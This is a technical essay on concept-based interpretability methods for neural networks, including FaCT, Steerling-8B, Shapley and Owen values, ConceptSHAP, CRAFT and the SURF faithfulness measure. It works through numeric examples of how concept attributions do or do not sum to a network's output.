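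In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise the use of channels for this reason. They also used features from DINOv2, a separate vision model, to measure how similar the image regions that activate the same concept are to each other, and subtracted the value for random regions. Channels scored 0.09, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.37. In a study with 38 volunteers, participants also found the autoencoder features easier to interpret. Both comparisons used a special type of network, so the gap may differ in ordinary ones.

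*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* proposes disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which replaces channels with subspaces. DRSA pairs the activation vector $a$ with a context vector $c$, which contains the information about the rest of the network that an attribution method needs. The total attribution is $a \cdot c$, so splitting $a$ also splits the total. The context vector takes the place of a class's fixed weights and can change from image to image.

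Vielhaben and colleagues point out that DRSA depends on an external attribution method and requires the subspaces to be perpendicular. There is no remainder if the subspaces fill the whole layer, but if the analyst keeps only some of them, the rest form the remainder. The algorithm chooses the subspaces, and people interpret them afterwards.

*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) takes a similar approach but explicitly labels the remainder. It looks for perpendicular directions, each with a threshold that determines whether its concept is present at a location. If it finds $I$ concepts in a layer with $D$ dimensions, it treats the other $D - I$ directions as a residual without an interpretation. A single direction can supply most of a logit, so the number of leftover directions does not measure the remainder's importance.

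### Networks that compute with their concepts

The methods so far explain a finished network, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose a model, FaCT, that computes its predictions from the concepts. A sparse autoencoder in the middle of an image classifier turns the activations into concept features, and the later layers receive only the activations it reconstructs from those features. The researchers set the number of features (8,192 or 16,384) and how many can be active at each location (8, 16 or 32), and training determines what each feature represents.

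The later layers are not linear in the usual sense. They use a design called B-cos, which has no constants and multiplies each weighted sum by a measure of how well the inputs line up with the weights. With $\hat w$ for the weights scaled to length one, a unit computes

$$f(x) = (\hat w \cdot x)\, |\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1}$$

For a given image, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit acts as a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such units does too, and each logit equals the sum of the concept contributions at any one layer. An early-layer concept for the colour yellow, for example, supplied 4.3% of the logit for a school bus. As with cell attributions, an analyst should not add scores from different layers.

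The contributions add up exactly to the output, but they do not predict the effect of removing a concept, because the weights applied to the concepts depend on the image. Suppose a unit has $B = 2$ and fixed weights of (0.6, 0.8), and that "ball" has an activation of 3 and "jersey" one of 4. The inputs line up perfectly with the fixed weights, so the output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 from "ball" and 3.2 from "jersey". Removing "ball" lowers the output by 2.44, to 2.56, and removing "jersey" lowers it by 3.92, to 1.08.

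Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore tested the contributions by removing concepts in order of importance and recording the drop in the highest logit and in accuracy. Both fell more steeply with FaCT's contributions than with older importance measures, such as saliency (based on slopes) and Sobol indices (based on variance). The advantage was largest in the earlier layers. In one of these layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions, because a small set of concepts contributes to every decision. The order based on contributions was still better when the researchers protected these concepts from deletion. This shows that the contributions rank concepts well, but not that their sizes are correct.

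FaCT has no remainder because the network never uses what the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This lowers accuracy slightly, by less than 3% on ImageNet in every version tested. The scores explain this modified network, not the original.

Because all classes share the same concepts, an analyst can also compare two logits concept by concept. When FaCT mistook basketball for volleyball, concepts that the researchers describe as a ball, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs contributed to both classes. The difference between the two logits is the sum of the differences in contributions, so a concept that adds equally to both has no effect on which class scores higher. The names of the concepts remain uncertain. An automatic labelling tool called the limbs concept "flexible" and the people in shirts "rugby", even though the researchers had picked the best of its three suggestions.

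### Known, unknown and left-over parts in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build an exact sum into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It generates text by filling in masked tokens. Just before the last layer, a concept module splits the vector $h$ at each position into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

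Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and $W_y$ is its output weights. The vector $\hat k$ combines known concepts, which have names, and $\hat u$ combines unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder is $\varepsilon$. An automated process extracted tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 known concepts. Annotators who did not know where the names came from rated a sample of them 3.98 out of 5 on average for how well they matched the associated words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people.

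The remainder is defined as whatever $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ leave out, so the sum would be exact even with random concept vectors. What matters is how little the model depends on the remainder. Training discourages this dependence by rebuilding $h$ from the concepts as closely as possible and by randomly switching off parts of $\varepsilon$. Madsen and colleagues measure the result as

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

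On text the model had not seen in training, the average was 0.876, below the 0.915 extrapolated from smaller models. The numerator includes the unknown concepts, so this does not mean that named concepts account for 87.6% of a logit. The measure also adds absolute values, so positive and negative contributions do not cancel as they do in the logit. If the known concepts contribute 5, the unknown ones −3 and the remainder 1, the logit is 3 and the measure is 0.89, although the remainder is a third of the logit.

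The exact sum modestly reduces performance. On standard benchmarks, the model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

Each known concept has its own vector and an activation between 0 and 1, so the model also divides $\hat k$ among the named concepts. A training penalty keeps the known part as a whole statistically separate from the unknown part, but it does not apply between two known concepts. "Animal" and "mammal" can therefore have similar vectors. Their contributions still fit into an exact sum because the other parts adjust, but the division of what they share depends on training. Texts that mention animals other than mammals help determine the vector for "animal". If two concepts always appear together with the same activation, the prediction depends only on the sum of their vectors, and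 any division of that sum between them would fit the text equally well.

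## Removing concepts together and dividing the total

Splitting the activations gives an exact sum only where the rest of the network is linear. In earlier layers, an analyst can remove every combination of concepts, record the output each time, and divide the total change among the concepts. This measures the overlap directly, but the result depends on how the analyst removes concepts and divides the overlap.

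### The value of a set of concepts

The value of a set of concepts is the output that the network keeps when only those concepts are present. Write $a_S$ for the activations after the analyst has removed everything except the concepts in the set $S$, and $a_\varnothing$ for the activations with nothing left. The value is then

$$v(S) = h(a_S) - h(a_\varnothing)$$

In an invented example, the "cab" logit for a photograph rises by 1 unit above this baseline. Keeping only "wheel" preserves 0.5 of the rise, keeping only "body" preserves 0.7, and keeping both preserves 0.8, which leaves a remainder of 0.2.

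The values of the two concepts taken alone sum to 1.2, which is more than they achieve together. The effect of removing each concept from the pair is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for "wheel" and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for "body", and these sum to only 0.4. An exact account needs a term that belongs to the pair:

$$I(\text{wheel}, \text{body}) = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{wheel}) - v(\text{body}) = 0.8 - 0.5 - 0.7 = -0.4$$

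The total is then 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.8. The interaction term, −0.4, is negative because "wheel" and "body" partly supply the same evidence, so adding their separate values counts that evidence twice. The term would be positive if each concept had more effect when the other was present. For example, if the network responded only when both were present, each concept's value alone would be 0, and the joint value and the interaction would both be 1.

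### Removing a concept that shares channels

These values depend on the analyst being able to remove "body" and leave "wheel" intact. When the concepts share channels, different ways of removing one give different values. The two-channel example from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. Its activations are (1.8, 0.6), the directions are (1, 0) for "wheel" and (0.8, 0.6) for "car", and the logit is the sum of the two channels, 2.4.

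| How the analyst keeps one concept | "Wheel" only | "Car" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the other concept's amount to zero | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Sets the other concept's channels to zero | 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | +1.80 |
| Projects out the other concept's direction | −0.12 | 0.60 | 2.40 | +1.92 |
| Keeps only the projection onto its own direction | 1.80 | 2.52 | 2.40 | −1.92 |

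The network in this example only adds, so the interactions in the last three rows come entirely from the way the concepts are removed. Zeroing the channels of "car" also deletes "wheel", because "car" uses both channels. Projecting out "car" leaves activations of (0.36, −0.48), but a layer that ends in a ReLU never produces a negative value. Setting amounts to zero avoids these problems here, but the amounts come from the joint solution, so they change when the analyst adds a concept to the list.

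The effect of replacing a concept with its average depends on which photographs are averaged. If cabs contain 0.9 units of "wheel" on average and this cab contains 1, the replacement lowers the logit by only 0.1, which shows only that this cab has about as much "wheel" as other cabs. Using the average over all photographs, most of which show no wheels, might lower the logit by 0.9. Replacing a shared channel with its average is even harder to interpret, because that average mixes both concepts.

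Editing the image produces only activations that the network can compute from an image. An edit changes a region, so it can separate a wheel from bodywork even if they share channels. But it can't separate a golf ball's dimples from its shape, because they occupy the same region, and erasing a car also erases its wheels. What fills the erased region also matters, because a grey patch may resemble something the network recognises.

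Published tests use many of these options. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, list methods that grey out pixels, paint over them, mask them, zero the network's weights or zero the concept amounts. They object that none of the common replacement values is sure to remove a concept completely without affecting others. Removal can also create inputs or activations unlike any in the network's training, and the network's output on these may mean little. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Any value reported for a set of concepts should therefore be accompanied by the removal method used.

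### Shapley values and a duplicate concept

Once the analyst has a value for every set, the Shapley value divides the total by averaging over all orders in which the $n$ concepts could be brought in:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In the cab example, "wheel" adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.3. "Body" adds 0.7 or 0.3, which gives 0.5. The scores sum to 0.8. Each score also equals the concept's value alone plus half of the interaction, so each concept loses 0.2 to the overlap.

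The equal split is a convention. In the earlier example, where either a roof sign or a chequered stripe is enough for "cab", each gets half the total, although erasing one alone changes nothing. Shapley values can also be the same even when the interaction depends on how concepts are removed. In the table above, projecting out the other concept's direction and keeping only a concept's own projection give interactions of opposite sign but the same Shapley values, 0.84 for "wheel" and 1.56 for "car".

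Suppose the analyst now adds "tyre" to the list, and it turns out to be an exact duplicate of "wheel". Once either of them is present, adding the other changes nothing. "Body" comes first in a third of the orders, where it adds 0.7, and adds 0.3 in the rest:

| Method | "Wheel" | "Tyre" | "Body" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, without "tyre" | 0.300 | – | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Shapley, with "tyre" | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.433 | 0.800 |
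| Owen, with "wheel" and "tyre" grouped | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The share for "body" falls from 0.500 to 0.433 although the network and the photograph are the same. With $k$ copies of "wheel" on the list, "body" receives $0.3 + 0.4/(k+1)$, which approaches 0.3, its effect when removed last, as $k$ grows. An analyst could make bodywork look less important just by listing more words for wheels.

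The Owen value prevents this if the analyst groups the duplicates beforehand. It divides the total between the groups as if each were a single concept, then divides each group's share among its members. "Body" returns to 0.5, and "wheel" and "tyre" share the 0.3 that "wheel" had before. If the analyst wrongly groups "wheel" with "body" and leaves "tyre" separate, the problem returns in another form, with scores of 0.15 for "wheel", 0.40 for "body" and 0.25 for "tyre". Exact synonyms are easy to group, but an analyst could reasonably either group or separate a pair such as "wheel" and "car", whose directions had a cosine of 0.8 in the earlier example.

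### ConceptSHAP divides recovered accuracy

The best-known use of Shapley values for concepts is ConceptSHAP, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), along with a method for discovering concepts. They value a set of concepts by its "completeness score", which measures how much of the network's accuracy can be recovered from those concepts alone. The name is confusing because the score doesn't measure whether attributions sum to an output.

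To compute it, they first measure how well each part of an image matches each concept in the set. A small additional network, $g$, learns to rebuild the layer's activations from these matches alone, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. With $A(S)$ for the best accuracy reached this way, $A_f$ for the original network's accuracy and $A_r$ for the accuracy of guessing, the score is

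$$\eta(S) = \frac{A(S) - A_r}{A_f - A_r}$$

If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time and the concepts allow 85% accuracy, the completeness score $\eta$ is 35/40, or 0.875. ConceptSHAP is the Shapley value with $\eta$ in place of $v$. Yeh and colleagues show that it is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency, the axiom that matters for adding scores, requires the concepts' scores to sum to $\eta$ for the whole list. The other three require that interchangeable concepts get equal scores, that a concept that never changes $\eta$ gets zero, and that when two completeness scores are added, each concept's scores under them are added too.

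One of their examples shows why testing concepts separately can fail. Each of $m$ concepts independently appears in half the images, and the output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Knowing any $m - 1$ of them allows no better than a guess at the output, so the full set scores 1 and every smaller set scores 0. The scores of the single concepts sum to 0, the drops in score from removing each concept from the full set sum to $m$, and ConceptSHAP gives each concept $1/m$.

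ConceptSHAP divides up accuracy over a dataset, so its scores can't be read as shares of one logit. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, two mostly negative and two mostly positive, with scores of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. They then added typical phrases for each concept to the test reviews. Phrases for the concept that scored 0.280 lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, whereas phrases for the one that scored 0.306 lowered it only to 0.364. They suspect that the higher-scoring concept helps the classifier recognise mildly negative reviews, which would raise accuracy without changing the output much.

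The four scores sum to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires them to sum to the completeness of the set, which is stated as 0.97. Rounding can't explain a gap of 0.07, but an approximate calculation might. A list of 53 concepts, such as the one Yeh and colleagues used for photographs of animals, has about $9 \times 10^{15}$ subsets, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that learning $g$ even once can take a long time.

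That list originally had 70 concepts. Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two whose directions had a dot product above 0.95, which removes exact duplicates like "tyre" but leaves pairs with a cosine of 0.8. When concepts are correlated, as when wheels and bodywork usually appear together, the learned network $g$ can infer one from the other, so a concept that the original network ignores may still recover accuracy and receive a positive score. ConceptSHAP then divides the information that the concepts carry, which can differ from the information that the original network uses.

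### Variance shares that sum to more than the whole

*CRAFT* (2023) also varies concepts together, but it measures how much the output fluctuates. It finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as a sum of concept vectors in amounts that can't be negative. It then multiplies each amount by a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each concept, and records the output $Y$ for many draws.

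The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, which comes from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis. With $M_{\sim i}$ for the random multipliers of all the other concepts, the index is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the other concepts are held fixed. It includes every interaction involving concept $i$, so an interaction between two concepts counts toward both of their indices, and one among three concepts counts toward all three.

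In the cab example, suppose the output for partial amounts $w$ of "wheel" and $b$ of "body" is $0.5w + 0.7b - 0.4wb$. If both amounts vary evenly between 0 and 1, "wheel" produces about 25% of the variance by itself, "body" 71% and their interaction 4%. Each concept's total index includes the interaction, so the indices are 29% and 75%, which sum to 104%. The excess can be much larger. In the odd-or-even example, with each of the $m$ concepts switched on or off at random, all of the variance comes from the interaction, so every total index is 100% and the indices sum to $m$ times 100%.

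Even without interactions, a concept's share of the variance differs from its share of the logit. Variance grows with the square of an effect, so a concept that contributes twice as much as another has an index four times as large. Squaring also removes the sign. If one concept contributes 5 and another −3 to a logit of 2, their indices are 74% and 26%, with no indication that the second concept counts against the class.

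Because CRAFT draws its multipliers independently, correlation in the data doesn't affect this calculation, but it would if the analyst used the concept amounts found in real photographs. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that when inputs are dependent, the effects of single variables can sum to more than the total variance, and the total effects can sum to less. In the earlier example with two concepts and a correlation of 0.6, these sums were 1.36 and 0.64.

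Shapley values applied to variance are called "Shapley effects" and sum to exactly one, as *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains. In the cab example they are about 27% and 73%. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that they can't distinguish an interaction in the model from a correlation between its inputs, although they look like percentages of responsibility because they are never negative. They can also fall outside the range between the two older measures, an input's effect alone and its total effect. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) describes a model, $X_1 + X_2X_3$, in which the Shapley effect of $X_3$ exceeds both when the absolute value of its correlation with another input is between about 0.66 and 0.78.

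CRAFT's scores were meant for ranking, and the evidence supports that use. In CRAFT's own tests, removing or restoring concepts in order of importance changed the logit faster with the Sobol order than with the TCAV order. But these tests zero the same amounts that the Sobol index varies, which gives that index an advantage. In a separate study, people learned to predict a classifier's answers from examples. For huskies and wolves, those who saw CRAFT explanations were right 95.5% of the time in the last of three sessions, compared with 62.9% for those who saw none. CRAFT didn't help with two species of fox, where people were right 49.4% of the time with explanations and 58.8% without. *FACE* (2025), a more recent method for finding concepts, still uses total Sobol indices.

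### Whether interaction terms mean anything

Instead of dividing the overlap among the concepts, an analyst can report it separately. The formula for a pair extends to a set of any size:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

Adding $I(S)$ over all sets gives the full output if the baseline is included. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) studies these terms for parts of an input, such as words or regions of an image. For example, in the sentence "he is a green hand", a network may respond to "green" and "hand" together as a phrase for a beginner, and masking either word removes that effect. Earlier work from the same group claimed that each set of parts with a large interaction is a concept the network has learned.

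Li and Zhang doubt that the exact sum supports this claim. For $n$ parts there are $2^n$ outputs and $2^n$ interaction terms, and the formula only converts one list into the other, so the sum would be exact even if the outputs were random numbers. They therefore looked for properties that this conversion alone would probably not produce.

They trained networks on tables, images and three-dimensional scans of objects. Only about 20 to 80 interactions per input were larger than 5% of the largest one. A list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80% of the large ones found in other inputs of the same category. Between 50 and 95% of one network's large interactions also appeared in a second network trained for the same task, compared with under 5% for randomly chosen sets. When an interaction recurred within a category, it had the same sign more than 80% of the time on average,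 where the lowest possible figure is 50%.

The researchers also created conditions in which they expected these patterns to fail. With wrong labels or noisy inputs, the interactions transferred less well and their signs became less consistent. When colour alone was enough to separate birds from background, the networks relied much less on combinations of regions. Because the tests can produce negative results, the positive results provide some evidence for the patterns.

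An interaction term may not correspond to one thing inside the network, because each term describes a set of concepts that must all be present. Evidence that several concepts duplicate therefore comes out as a series of positive and negative terms. With "wheel", "tyre" and "body" on the list, there are seven terms: 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 for single concepts, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.4 for pairs, and 0.4 for all three. The same values also follow from three positive amounts: 0.1 if "wheel" or "tyre" is present, 0.3 if "body" is present, and 0.4 if any of them is. Both accounts are exact, but the shorter one makes the duplication obvious. Li and Zhang extract some either-or terms to obtain fewer large interactions, so the small number they find depends partly on how they write the sum.

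Interactions also call for caution because the removal method can create them. In the two-channel network, an interaction of 1.92 came only from projecting out a shared direction, and such an artefact could recur in similar images and networks. Li and Zhang replace masked parts with averages, zeros or the centre of the object, depending on the data. They conclude that it is still hard to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

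### Where the methods agree

Many of these choices stop mattering when the rest of the network is linear and the analyst has already fixed the concept vectors and amounts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, treat the amount $u_i$ of each concept as an input and apply standard attribution methods to it. In the last layer before the logit, with $V_i$ for the concept vector and $W$ for the class's weights, three common methods all reduce to

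$$\varphi_i = u_i\, (V_i \cdot W)$$

The three are slope multiplied by input, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which sets one amount to zero and measures the change. (The paper has an extra factor of one half for integrated gradients, which must be a mistake, since the attributions would then sum to half the change in the logit.) Every interaction term is zero in this case, so the Shapley value is the same number too.

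Other methods still differ. Take 2 units of "wheel" and 1 of "car", with the vectors and weights from the two-channel example and no constant, so that the logit is 3.4:

| Method | "Wheel" | "Car" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, Shapley | 2.00 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Slope alone | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| RISE (average output when the concept is fully present) | 2.70 | 2.40 | 5.10 |
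| Total Sobol index | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| VarGrad (variance of the slope) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slope alone ranks "car" first because it doesn't account for how much of each concept the photograph contains. RISE ranks the concepts correctly, but each score includes half of the full logit, so the scores don't sum to the logit. The Sobol indices sum to 1 here because the concepts don't interact, but they differ from the concepts' shares of the logit, which are 0.59 and 0.41.

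Fel and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, slope multiplied by input, occlusion and RISE are optimal in this layer under three tests that remove or add concepts. This guarantee holds for a given set of concept vectors and amounts, and does not account for overlap between the vectors, which determines the amounts. It applies to the activations rebuilt from the concepts, which had a relative error of 0.57 to 0.75 on three image classifiers with non-negative matrix factorisation, where 0 would be perfect. The vectors can also change with the images used to find them, much more with principal component analysis than with non-negative factorisation. Two analysts using the same importance formula can therefore report different scores because they started from different concepts.

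### Comparing the sum with the network's output

Whether published scores add up to what the network computes is something one can test. Kumar and Ahuja do this with a measure called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It predicts each class's logit $y_i$ from the explanation alone, by multiplying the amount of each concept $P_k$ by its stated importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adding the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P_k$$

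SURF then compares these sums with the real outputs for every class. One error measure is the average absolute difference between the logits. The other converts the logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

Earlier measures allowed much more complicated calculations between the explanation and the output. Yeh and colleagues' measure uses the learned network $g$, which had about a million parameters in this comparison. Neither this measure nor the one from a method called ICE uses the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja exposed the problem by deliberately making explanations worse. They started with the class's own output weights as its concept, which reproduces the logit perfectly, then randomised the importance scores, and finally randomised the concepts too.

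SURF's probability error rose from 0.000 to 0.862 and then to 0.883. The ICE measure still gave a perfect score when only the importances were random. With one version of the measure from Yeh and colleagues, agreement with the network's predicted class was 9% for the perfect explanation and 98% for the completely random one. A flexible enough $g$ can apparently recover the network's prediction from random directions, so a high completeness score is weak evidence that the listed concepts explain anything.

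They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into object categories, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Average logit error | Probability error | Agreement on the top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD (a variant of MCD) | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
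| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The completely random explanation had a logit error of 3.17 on this network, so the sums from the last four methods matched the logits no better than random ones did. ICE still picked the network's top class 98.9% of the time. Picking that class only requires its sum to be the largest, which can happen even if all the sums are far off.

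Some of these errors reflect what the scores were designed for. Sobol indices and ConceptSHAP scores aren't on the scale of a logit, so multiplying them by an amount may not give a contribution. They match poorly for this reason, but may still be useful for ranking. With MCD, SURF leaves out the remainder because no user can interpret it, so the error measures how much the named concepts don't cover.

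Kumar and Ahuja suggest another cause. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts for "cab" may describe a photograph of a dog badly and distort its "cab" logit. Adding more concepts steadily improved MCD and HU-MCD until the gains levelled off, but several other methods barely improved or got worse. SURF currently applies only to the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum.

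An analyst can run the same check on additive scores by comparing their sum with the logit for every class, including on images of other classes, and reporting the difference. A close match would still not determine how to divide the total among the concepts, just as the exact splits in the two-channel example did not. The explanation that gets a perfect SURF score only restates the network's output weights.
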